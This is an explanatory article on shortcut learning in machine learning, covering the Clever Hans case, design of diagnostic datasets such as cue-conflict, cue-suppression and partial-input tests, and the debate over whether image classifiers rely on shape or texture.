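# Diagnostic datasets and the shortcut solutions they exposed in trained models

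## What is a shortcut, and how can a dataset expose one?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, spell and keep track of the calendar. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions aloud or on written cards, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Machine learning researchers now use his name for trained models that reach right answers in ways their designers did not intend. To find these models, researchers build diagnostic datasets, which are test sets that work on much the same principle as the experiments that exposed the horse.

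A commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of Berlin's zoo, looked for tricks behind Clever Hans's answers in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). In 49 trials, Hans faced a numeral on a card that no person present could see, and he tapped the right number 8% of the time. In 42 trials with a questioner who knew the number, he was right 98% of the time. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 sums right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the sum.

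The cue turned out to be the questioner's posture. A questioner would lean forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans would start tapping. At the right count the questioner's head would jerk up, barely visibly, and Hans would stop. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst then gave cues that conflicted with the correct answer. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results.

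That last result is the most convincing. A horse who could add but disliked blinders, or was unsettled by a questioner who didn't know the answer, might also have failed the earlier tests, but he would not have tapped 14.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026), an audit of clinical speech recordings, uses the term "Clever Hans effect" for models that perform well by exploiting features that are irrelevant to the task but happen to correlate with the correct labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an early example from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures.

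### Shortcuts and intended solutions

An algorithm trains a model by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it answers most of a large set of labelled examples correctly. Developers then score the model on an ordinary test set, which contains held-out examples from the same source as the training examples. The intended solution is the way the designers meant the task to be solved. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the ordinary test set but fails where the intended solution would still work. Both rely on cues, which are properties of the input that could be used to answer, such as an object's outline or the word "not". A diagnostic dataset is a test set built so that rival solutions to the same task give different answers.

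Most of this vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). Earlier work on the problem was scattered under names such as "dataset bias", "covariate shift" and "Clever Hans". They brought it together with a taxonomy that sorts decision rules into nested categories, which they illustrated with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

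The outermost box holds every possible rule, including useless ones like "answer star if any pixel is white", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The next box holds the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new pictures from the same source. A smaller box holds the rules that also pass the ordinary test. The innermost box holds the intended solution, which still works when the pictures differ systematically from the training set. Shortcuts are the rules between the last two boxes, which pass the ordinary test but fail on systematically different pictures.

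In the toy task, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. So at least three rules pass the ordinary test: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels and one on location. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the answer. It is hard to call this the network's mistake, because the preference for shape over location comes from people, and nothing in the training pictures favoured it. A test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on. Randomising only the sizes, for example, would have exposed a network that counted white pixels but not one that used location.

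*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a later survey, formalizes this dependence on intention. The designers' purpose determines which input features are relevant. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a model that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. If the model is meant to judge the bird by its body, water in the background is a spurious cue, but if it is meant to judge by habitat, the water is relevant and the body is the spurious cue. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those introduced by data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can remove the correlation with the signature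 but not the one with water.

Five kinds of system recur in this research. A convolutional network is an image model that applies the same small filters to every part of a picture, which makes location hard to exploit. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a network could not have used the star-and-moon shortcut. A transformer relates each piece of its input to the other pieces through a mechanism called attention, and can process both text and images. A fine-tuned language encoder is a transformer that is first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, mostly by filling in hidden words, and then trained further on one labelled task. BERT is the best known. A large language model is a much larger transformer trained to continue text, and users can give it tasks in plain language. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text.

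### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

The standard illustration of a shortcut comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. This was a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) had already reported a similar failure in real recognition systems, which did poorly on animals in locations absent from their training data. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) later turned the cows and camels into a synthetic problem. In it, animal and background agree 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, and the numbers representing the animal are a hundred times smaller than those representing the background.

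An ordinary test cannot settle which rule a model uses. In a made-up test set of 1,000 photographs, half show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses the animal is right 96% of the time, because a few animals are blurred or half hidden. A rule that uses only the ground is right 95% of the time. If the obscured animals are spread evenly over the usual and unusual backgrounds, the two rules give the same answer on 914 photographs. On the remaining 86, the animal rule is right 48 times and the ground rule 38 times. That difference of ten photographs is about what luck in drawing the sample could produce.

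To tell the rules apart, we can test them on photographs where they disagree, such as a second set in which every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The rule based on the ground scores 0% on this set, while the rule based on the animal still scores 96%, provided that the editing has not made the animals harder to see.

Real models seldom follow one rule throughout. Suppose that a model uses the ground on three quarters of the swapped photographs and the animal on the rest. It scores a quarter of 96%, which is 24%. Dividing 24% by 96% recovers the share of photographs on which the model used the animal only if it follows no third rule. Another model might follow the ground on 52% of the photographs and answer arbitrarily on the other 48%, because a camel on a lawn is unlike anything in its training set. Half of those arbitrary answers would be right, so this model would also score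 24% without ever using the animal.

### Why a score far below chance carries more information

A score of 50% on the swapped photographs does not distinguish between several very different models. The model might be guessing between the two possible answers, answering "cow" every time, or using the ground on 48% of the pictures and the animal on the rest. It might also be unable to recognise anything in edited photographs.

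A score of 24% has far fewer possible explanations than a score of 50%. Guessing gets half the answers right and using the animal gets more than half, so neither can bring the score below 50%. Only a cue that systematically points to the wrong animal can do that. If the score is *s*, such a cue must have decided at least 1 − 2*s* of the answers, which is 52% for a score of 24% and zero for a score of 50%. If the model used only the ground rule, the animal rule and guesswork, the ground decided between 52% and 75% of the answers, so the model cannot have ignored it.

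Luck is easy to rule out too. On 100 photographs, a guesser gets between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, and gets 24 or fewer less than once in a million attempts. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends that hearing tests use a lower limit of this kind alongside the usual upper one, because scores below it can reveal a patient who is faking or a fault in the procedure.

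In a forensic psychiatry case, Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, examined a theft suspect who claimed that he could not do single-digit sums. Shown two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, the man chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who really could not tell would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row wrong. He had to know the right answer to avoid it so reliably. A score at chance does not provide this evidence. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that about 45–50% of people who fake a deficit deliberately mix right and wrong answers, and so look the same as people who have one.

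The comparison with models is limited because the suspect knew the value of the coins, whereas a model that relies on the ground may not have learned anything about cows. Its low score shows that the model uses something in the picture that lines up with the wrong label. That something may not be the ground if the designers left in other features that vary with it. If every patch of sand is also beige, the model may be relying on colour, and it would then call a cow on a beige carpet a camel as well.

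### Four designs and their controls

In a **cue conflict** design, two cues in one input point to different answers. Pfungst's 14 taps were a cue conflict, and so are the swapped photographs. The best-known example is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CNN is short for convolutional network.) Results on such pictures are usually summarised as shape bias, which is the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. A model that gives the shape's category 200 times in 1,000, the texture's 600 times and something else 200 times has a shape bias of 25%. So does a model that gives them 20, 60 and 920 times, even though 92% of its answers match neither cue. A study therefore needs to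 report how many answers matched either cue.

A diagnostic dataset also needs recognisable components. Geirhos and colleagues built their pictures only from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly when shown separately, and they told their human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. They still acknowledged that a substantial share of the finished pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

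Balancing shape and texture is harder. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in these pictures covered more area than the shape, because it filled the background as well as the object, and that it also carried colours and bits of contour. The human baseline was biased towards shape, since people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

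**Cue suppression.** Here the experimenter weakens or removes one cue and measures the loss of accuracy. The blinders were an early version. The design answers a different question from a cue conflict, as Burgert and colleagues stress: a conflict shows which cue a model prefers, while suppression shows its reliance, meaning how much accuracy it loses without the cue. The two can come apart completely. Here are three possible models on the cows and camels, with a third set of photographs in which plain grey replaces the ground:

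| What the model uses | Ordinary photographs | Ground swapped | Ground replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal only | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| The ground only, guessing without it | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| The ground, with the animal as a fallback | 95% | 0% | 96% |

The last two models behave the same when the cues conflict, but only one of them needs the ground. Another useful test is to suppress the intended cue. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a study in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect how well certain models classified COVID-19, which suggests that those models did not base their diagnoses on the lungs.

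The main control is to check that a manipulation removes the intended cue and leaves the others intact. Von Osten's first blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and in those he was right 72% of the time. Counting them as "not seen", as von Osten did, would suggest that the horse did not need to see the questioner. To check for this kind of problem, Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape their image filters left in 800 photographs. Cutting a picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces left the texture measure at 100% of its original value and the shape measure at 18%. Their preferred filter for removing texture left 80% of the shape but also 52% of the texture. Because so much texture remained, a small loss of accuracy under this filter is weaker evidence that a model does not rely on the targeted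 cue than a small loss under shuffling would be.

Suppression also makes images unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that networks might do badly on their silhouettes and line drawings because the networks had never seen such images in training, regardless of how they used texture. A human baseline helps to show whether the altered images are still recognisable, but not how unfamiliar they are to a network. Burgert and colleagues showed people the same filtered images as the models, with category names instead of icons and a "not clear" button for images they could not make out.

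A **partial-input test** gives the model only part of the input, which should not be enough to answer. Pfungst also did this by leaving out the question, and Hans answered just as accurately. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the steps. The experimenter chooses which part to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set and scores it on the reduced test set. If the animals were cut out of the cow and camel photographs, a model could still score 95% by using only the ground.

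A high score from a model given only part of the input shows that the test can be passed without the rest, but not that a model given the whole input ignores the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). A model given only the hypothesis scored 70%, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences. They then took examples that simple models already got right, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. The model given both sentences scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% where "left open" became "entailed",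 so the paper's title is slightly too strong.

A low score from a model that sees only half the input does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues built a version of an NLI dataset with a code word in each sentence. When the premise contained A, the label was entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F and neither if it contained D. Two other premise words followed similar rules. Neither sentence's code word predicts the label on its own, but a model that sees both can use them to label every pair correctly without understanding the sentences.

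Researchers often build diagnostic language datasets from templates, which are sentence frames that a program fills with words. "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not entail "The pilot thanked the nurse", though the two share every word, while "The nurse and the pilot slept" does entail "The pilot slept". A model that answers "entailed" whenever the words overlap gets the second pair right and the first wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses pairs like these in its HANS dataset, whose controls are a good model for this kind of design. Half of the pairs have the answer that the suspected rule would give, since otherwise a model could pass by always denying entailment. The nouns and verbs make plausible sentences in either order, so a model can't find the answer from common sense about who does what to whom. The templates use only verbs that occur at least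 50 times in the training data in the required constructions.

The human baseline shows that the items are solvable, and it also suggests that crowd workers did not rely on shared words to solve them. They scored only 76%, against 97% for linguists, so some of the sentences are clearly difficult. But they were right about equally often whether the answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%). Had they relied on shared words, they would have done well on the first group and badly on the second. The weakness of templates is that they are narrow, so a model trained on sentences from the same templates can pass by memorising them. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility about their own retraining experiments.

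In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. The last criterion is a sensible way to direct limited effort, but it also makes published diagnostic datasets a poor sample for estimating how often models take shortcuts, because a test that every model passed would probably never have become a dataset.

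## Do image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture?

Geirhos and colleagues made their picture of a cat with an elephant's skin to test the common belief that convolutional networks build up the shapes of objects from edges. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically detects edges at particular positions and angles, and the second detects small arrangements of them. The third may combine these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers recognise objects as combinations of parts. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis. Their alternative, the texture hypothesis, was that surfaces such as fur or skin matter more to a network than an object's overall shape.

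### Earlier evidence for and against shape

The shape hypothesis had some experimental support. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) tested three networks on pictures of 61 everyday objects. The networks correctly named about 80–90% of the colour pictures. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for greyscale pictures and by another 30 for black silhouettes, but stayed far above chance.

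Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a test that psychologists use on children. They showed a network a picture of an object, such as a silver tuning fork, and pictures of a black tuning fork (same shape) and a silver guitar capo (same colour). They then measured which of the two the network represented as more similar to the first. The object with the same shape was the closer match 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. Because the test compared shape with colour, a network that ignored colour and matched surface texture could also have done well wherever two objects of the same shape had the same kind of surface.

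Other results were evidence against reliance on shape. A photographic negative keeps every outline and reverses the brightness, so a network that relied on outlines should still recognise the object. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a network scored 79.7% on ordinary pictures and 38.7% on their negatives. A second network, trained on both kinds, scored about 78% on each. For a third, the experimenters gave the negatives different labels from the originals, so that shape alone could not separate the classes, and it still classified about 75% of both correctly. All three did similarly well on ordinary pictures, so their accuracy there revealed very little about how each one used shape.

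Line drawings were even harder to classify. In *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, Ballester and Araujo (2016) tested two networks trained mostly on photographs on 80 sketches in each of nine categories. AlexNet's top ten predictions included "safety pin" for 79 of the 80 aeroplanes, and GoogLeNet's included "hook, claw" for all 80. For the horses, AlexNet ranked the correct label 724th out of 1,000 on average, worse than a random ordering.

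Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much a network could do with texture alone. Their description of texture uses the responses of the network's filters. For two filters *i* and *j*, it multiplies their responses at each position *k* in the picture and adds up the products:

*G*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *F*<sub>ik</sub> *F*<sub>jk</sub>

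The sum records which features occur together but not where in the picture. A simple classifier given only these sums, taken from a late layer of the network VGG-19, reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five best guesses out of 1,000.) This is weaker evidence against the shape hypothesis than it seems, because filters in late layers respond to large regions of a picture, and the sums may still contain the shapes inside those regions even though they discard the regions' positions.

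### BagNets and the evidence in small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) avoided this problem by limiting the size of the regions in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They altered ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, so that each filter could respond only to a small square of the image. They called the result a BagNet and built versions with squares of 9, 17 and 33 pixels a side.

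A BagNet scores every patch of an image separately for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. It averages each category's scores over all the patches and outputs the category with the highest average, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect on its answer. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

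ImageNet pictures enter the network at 224 by 224 pixels, so a 9-by-9 patch covers about one six-hundredth of the picture. A BagNet using patches of that size reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. With 17-by-17 patches, it matched AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012.

A BagNet's output is a plain average over image patches, so it is easy to look up which patches contributed most. The BagNets often identified a tench, a kind of fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for photographs. They identified book jackets mainly by the lettering, which led them to mistake printed T-shirts for books. They also used beaks to identify flamingos, and the place where the suit meets the neck to identify grooms. Beaks and fingers are small shapes, so these results are better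 evidence for the use of local features in general than for the use of texture in particular.

BagNets are a kind of partial-input test, so their scores do not show that an ordinary network ignores the overall shape. Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks for signs of the same strategy. When they scrambled pictures to keep the local features but destroy the global arrangement, the accuracy of the VGG-16 network fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder. In a BagNet, the effect of masking several separate patches is the sum of their individual effects, and in VGG-16 it was close to that sum. Deeper networks, including ResNet-50, combined distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did.

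### Why silhouettes and edge drawings did not settle it

Geirhos and colleagues first tested shape and texture separately. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and made silhouettes and edge drawings from them. Five categories were animals, such as bears and cats, five were vehicles, and six were household objects, such as ovens and chairs. The researchers also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. A car or a bottle has no such distinctive surface, so for man-made objects they used pictures crowded with many copies of the object.

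Geirhos and colleagues report these accuracies, where guessing would score about 6%:

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 44% | 49% | 48% | 54% | 75% |
| Edge drawings | 40% | 28% | 24% | 18% | 87% |
| Textures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The four networks' perfect scores on textures don't measure how well they recognise textures, because the experimenters had replaced any texture that one of the networks got wrong. The networks may have scored low on silhouettes and edges because they make little use of shape, but it could also be because such pictures differ from the ones they were trained on.

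The results in the table make this a serious concern. An edge drawing contains more information about shape than a silhouette because it includes the object's inner contours. People did better with the extra lines, but all four networks did worse, with ResNet-50 dropping from 54% to 18%. A failure to use shape would not by itself explain why adding contours hurt the networks' performance. The sketches they classified as safety pins suggest that they treated the lines themselves as thin objects.

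### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine shape and texture while keeping the pictures closer to photographs. Gatys (2016) developed this method with the same two colleagues, building on their earlier description of texture. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its sums of filter products match those of the elephant skin image, while keeping its filter responses close to those of the cat image. The new picture has the cat's contours and the elephant's skin texture.

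Pairing 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories gives 256 combinations. The experimenters made five pictures of each, or 1,280 in all. They excluded 80 from the analysis because the shape and texture belonged to the same category, such as a bicycle with the texture of bicycles. That left 1,200 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted.

People and networks classified the same pictures. On each trial, a person looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then at the picture for 200. A burst of visual noise followed for another 200 milliseconds to limit the feedback between brain areas that continues after a glimpse, since the networks process a picture in a single forward pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object the person saw and did not mention shape or texture. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories,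 and the experimenters converted their answers to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The study collected 48,560 trials from 97 people over nine experiments. The main human result comes from ten of them, aged 20 to 29, who each classified all 1,280 conflict pictures in a session of about 47 minutes.

The measure of interest was shape bias. If *n*<sub>s</sub> is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*<sub>t</sub> the number that match the texture, then

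shape bias = *n*<sub>s</sub> / (*n*<sub>s</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub>)

If a network's answers match the shape in 180 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture in 620 and neither in 400, its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620), or 22.5%. The formula leaves out the 400 answers that match neither cue.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, meaning that when they named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified the cat with the elephant's skin as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat. AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks and the least accurate on ImageNet, was the closest to people.

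Some control experiments strengthen the contrast. Another ten people saw the same pictures with instructions to click on the texture and ignore the shape, and they still had a substantial shape bias. A much deeper network, a very wide one and a very compact one also had a texture bias, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

When the experimenters instead created the conflict by cutting silhouettes out of texture pictures, people still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), published the following month, reported a similar test of VGG-19. It used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The network assigned a higher probability to the texture's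 category for 23 pictures and to the shape's for 17, which is too close to even to show an overall preference.

In that study, the network gave the shape's category a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Both probabilities were often small, since the network's best guess matched the shape for only 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture for only 4. The size of the texture bias depends on how the experimenter creates the conflict between shape and texture, and researchers later questioned whether style transfer gives the two cues equal weight.

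### Training on pictures without useful texture

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the labels in ImageNet, then changing the training pictures should change how much they rely on it. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture no longer predicts the label in these pictures, while the large contours mostly survive. The researchers used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one behind the conflict pictures, so that a network could not raise its shape bias just by learning the quirks of one method.

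They then trained and tested ResNet-50 and the three BagNets on both collections. These are the top-5 accuracies:

| | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Trained and tested on Stylized | Trained on Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
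| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The third column of figures is a check on the new dataset. Limiting a network to 9-pixel patches lowers its accuracy by about 23 points on ordinary ImageNet and by 69 points on the stylized version, even after training on stylized pictures. So the repainting removed most of the local evidence from the new dataset, and a network needs larger structures to do well on it.

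An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on the stylized pictures. The same architecture reached 79.0% after training on them, so the pictures contained enough information to classify most of them correctly. If the designers meant the network to recognise objects wherever their contours are still visible, its usual solution is a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues called it. Some of the failure could again come from unfamiliarity, since the network's training images contained little brushwork.

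In the other direction, the network trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took this as evidence that shape-based features carry over well. The score is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they started from a network already trained on ImageNet. That head start probably doesn't explain the whole score, since the BagNets had it too, and the one with 9-pixel patches still fell from 70.0% to 10.9% on ordinary photographs when trained on stylized pictures.

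Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict pictures from 22% to 81%, and in many categories it was nearly as high as in people. AlexNet and VGG-16 changed in a similar way.

This is good evidence that the texture bias does not come from the architecture alone, since a convolutional network can learn to classify mostly by shape when texture stops predicting the label. Ordinary ImageNet does not require a network to classify by shape, as the BagNets had already shown. This does not show that ImageNet forces a network to prefer texture, because its photographs also contain shape. Why training settles on one sufficient cue over another is a separate question. A network with a low shape bias might also still represent shape but classify by other cues, which Baker and colleagues call "the latency problem".

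### Effects on detection and on distorted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that relying on shape makes networks more useful. They used their networks as the first stage of an object detector, a system that draws a box around each object and labels it. The best version had trained on ordinary and stylized pictures together, then on ordinary ones again. It raised the standard detection score from 70.7 to 75.1 on the Pascal VOC benchmark and from 52.3 to 55.2 on MS COCO. Its accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the first guess, also rose from 76.1% to 76.7%.

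They said detection improved because boxes follow an object's outline. But the network with the 81% shape bias, which was trained only on stylized pictures, scored 70.6 and 51.9, slightly below the ordinary network on both benchmarks. If shape bias were enough to improve detection, that network should have beaten the ordinary one too. Training on the mixture may have helped for another reason, such as the greater variety of pictures.

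The results on distorted pictures are also mixed. The network trained only on stylized pictures handled added noise, low contrast and most of the other distortions in the study's main comparison better than the ordinary network did. It approached human performance without having trained on any of these distortions. But it did worse than the ordinary network on blurred pictures, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges.

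On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, lower error scores are better. The ordinary network scored 76.7, the one trained only on stylized pictures 77.3, and the one trained on both sets 69.3. Compared with the ordinary network, the one trained only on stylized pictures did better on random noise (71.2 against 79.8 for one type) and worse on changes in brightness (79.0 against 56.6). Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to shape, which stays relatively stable when noise disrupts texture. That fits the noise results, but changing the brightness also leaves shapes intact. The stylized-only network's first guess was also less accurate on undistorted photographs (60.2% against 76.1%), which probably explains part of its poor result on brightness.

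## Did the texture finding survive closer tests?

Geirhos and colleagues had shown that a convolutional network can learn to favour shape, but not why ordinary training leads it to favour texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) first tested whether texture is easier for such networks to learn. The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify pictures with conflicting cues, once by shape and once by texture. Their fairest comparison used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's, because the two tasks then differ only in letter size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter from fewer pictures and with less training.

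That pointed to something in ImageNet training. Developers usually alter training pictures at random to give a network more varied examples, a practice called data augmentation. The standard method crops a random region covering 8% to 100% of each picture and rescales it to the network's input size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tried.

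Combining several changes had a much larger effect. Starting again from random crops, they added colour distortion, blur and noise, allowed no crop smaller than 64% of the picture, applied the alterations more often and trained for three times as long. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Its answers matched the shape in 38.3% of the conflict pictures, up from 11.7%, so the increase in shape bias did not come only from fewer texture answers. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

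Architecture mattered much less. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and a version with attention in place of convolution had one of 20.2%. Learning without labels seemed to increase shape bias in some cases, but augmentation explained at least part of the increase. SimCLR, which trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, while ordinary labelled training with the same augmentation produced 40.4%.

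All of these percentages come from the original conflict pictures, so they are only as good as the pictures.

### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Later work supports two of the objections that Burgert and colleagues raised to the conflict pictures. One was that the texture covered the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports a retest of 86 networks with the texture removed from the background. The networks' shape bias rose substantially, about as much as it does with training on stylized pictures, even though the networks had not changed.

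The other was that the "texture" was not purely texture. Style transfer copies a texture by matching sums of filter products. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) examined whether those sums capture what people mean by texture. They took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds, such as striped or bumpy, and used a program to group them by how similar their sums were. Even with the best of 12 networks, the groups carried only about half of the information needed to identify the human category. A program trained on the human labels might have extracted more.

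Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They collected 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each. Cutting a photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a six-by-six grid also disrupts local shape, meaning the shape of parts. A smoothing filter that spares strong edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy on each kind of altered picture as a share of accuracy on the originals:

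| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
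| CLIP (transformer trained on captioned pictures) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The claim that the networks have no inherent texture bias is well supported. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape, and a transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50. The paper acknowledges that some of the improvement may be due to familiarity, because modern training recipes can include augmentations that resemble the shuffling. EfficientNet's 24% shows that a newer convolutional network does not necessarily do better.

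The claim about local shape is weaker because it compares two columns of the table, and the shuffling removed shape much more thoroughly than the smoothing filter removed texture. If the filter had been as thorough, ResNet-50 might have lost far more than a fifth of its accuracy. Shuffling also creates hard edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network that relies on small features of any kind.

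Comparing people and networks within one column is safer, and that comparison partly supports the original contrast. When the filter reduced texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. So this network relied on texture considerably more than people did, even if it relied still more on local shape.

The same method gave different results outside everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five medical and five satellite datasets. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy without colour, which is informative in skin and tissue images. Chest X-rays were an exception because they have no colour. The satellite networks depended on texture more than the others did, and also lost accuracy without colour. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so texture is probably part of the intended solution there.

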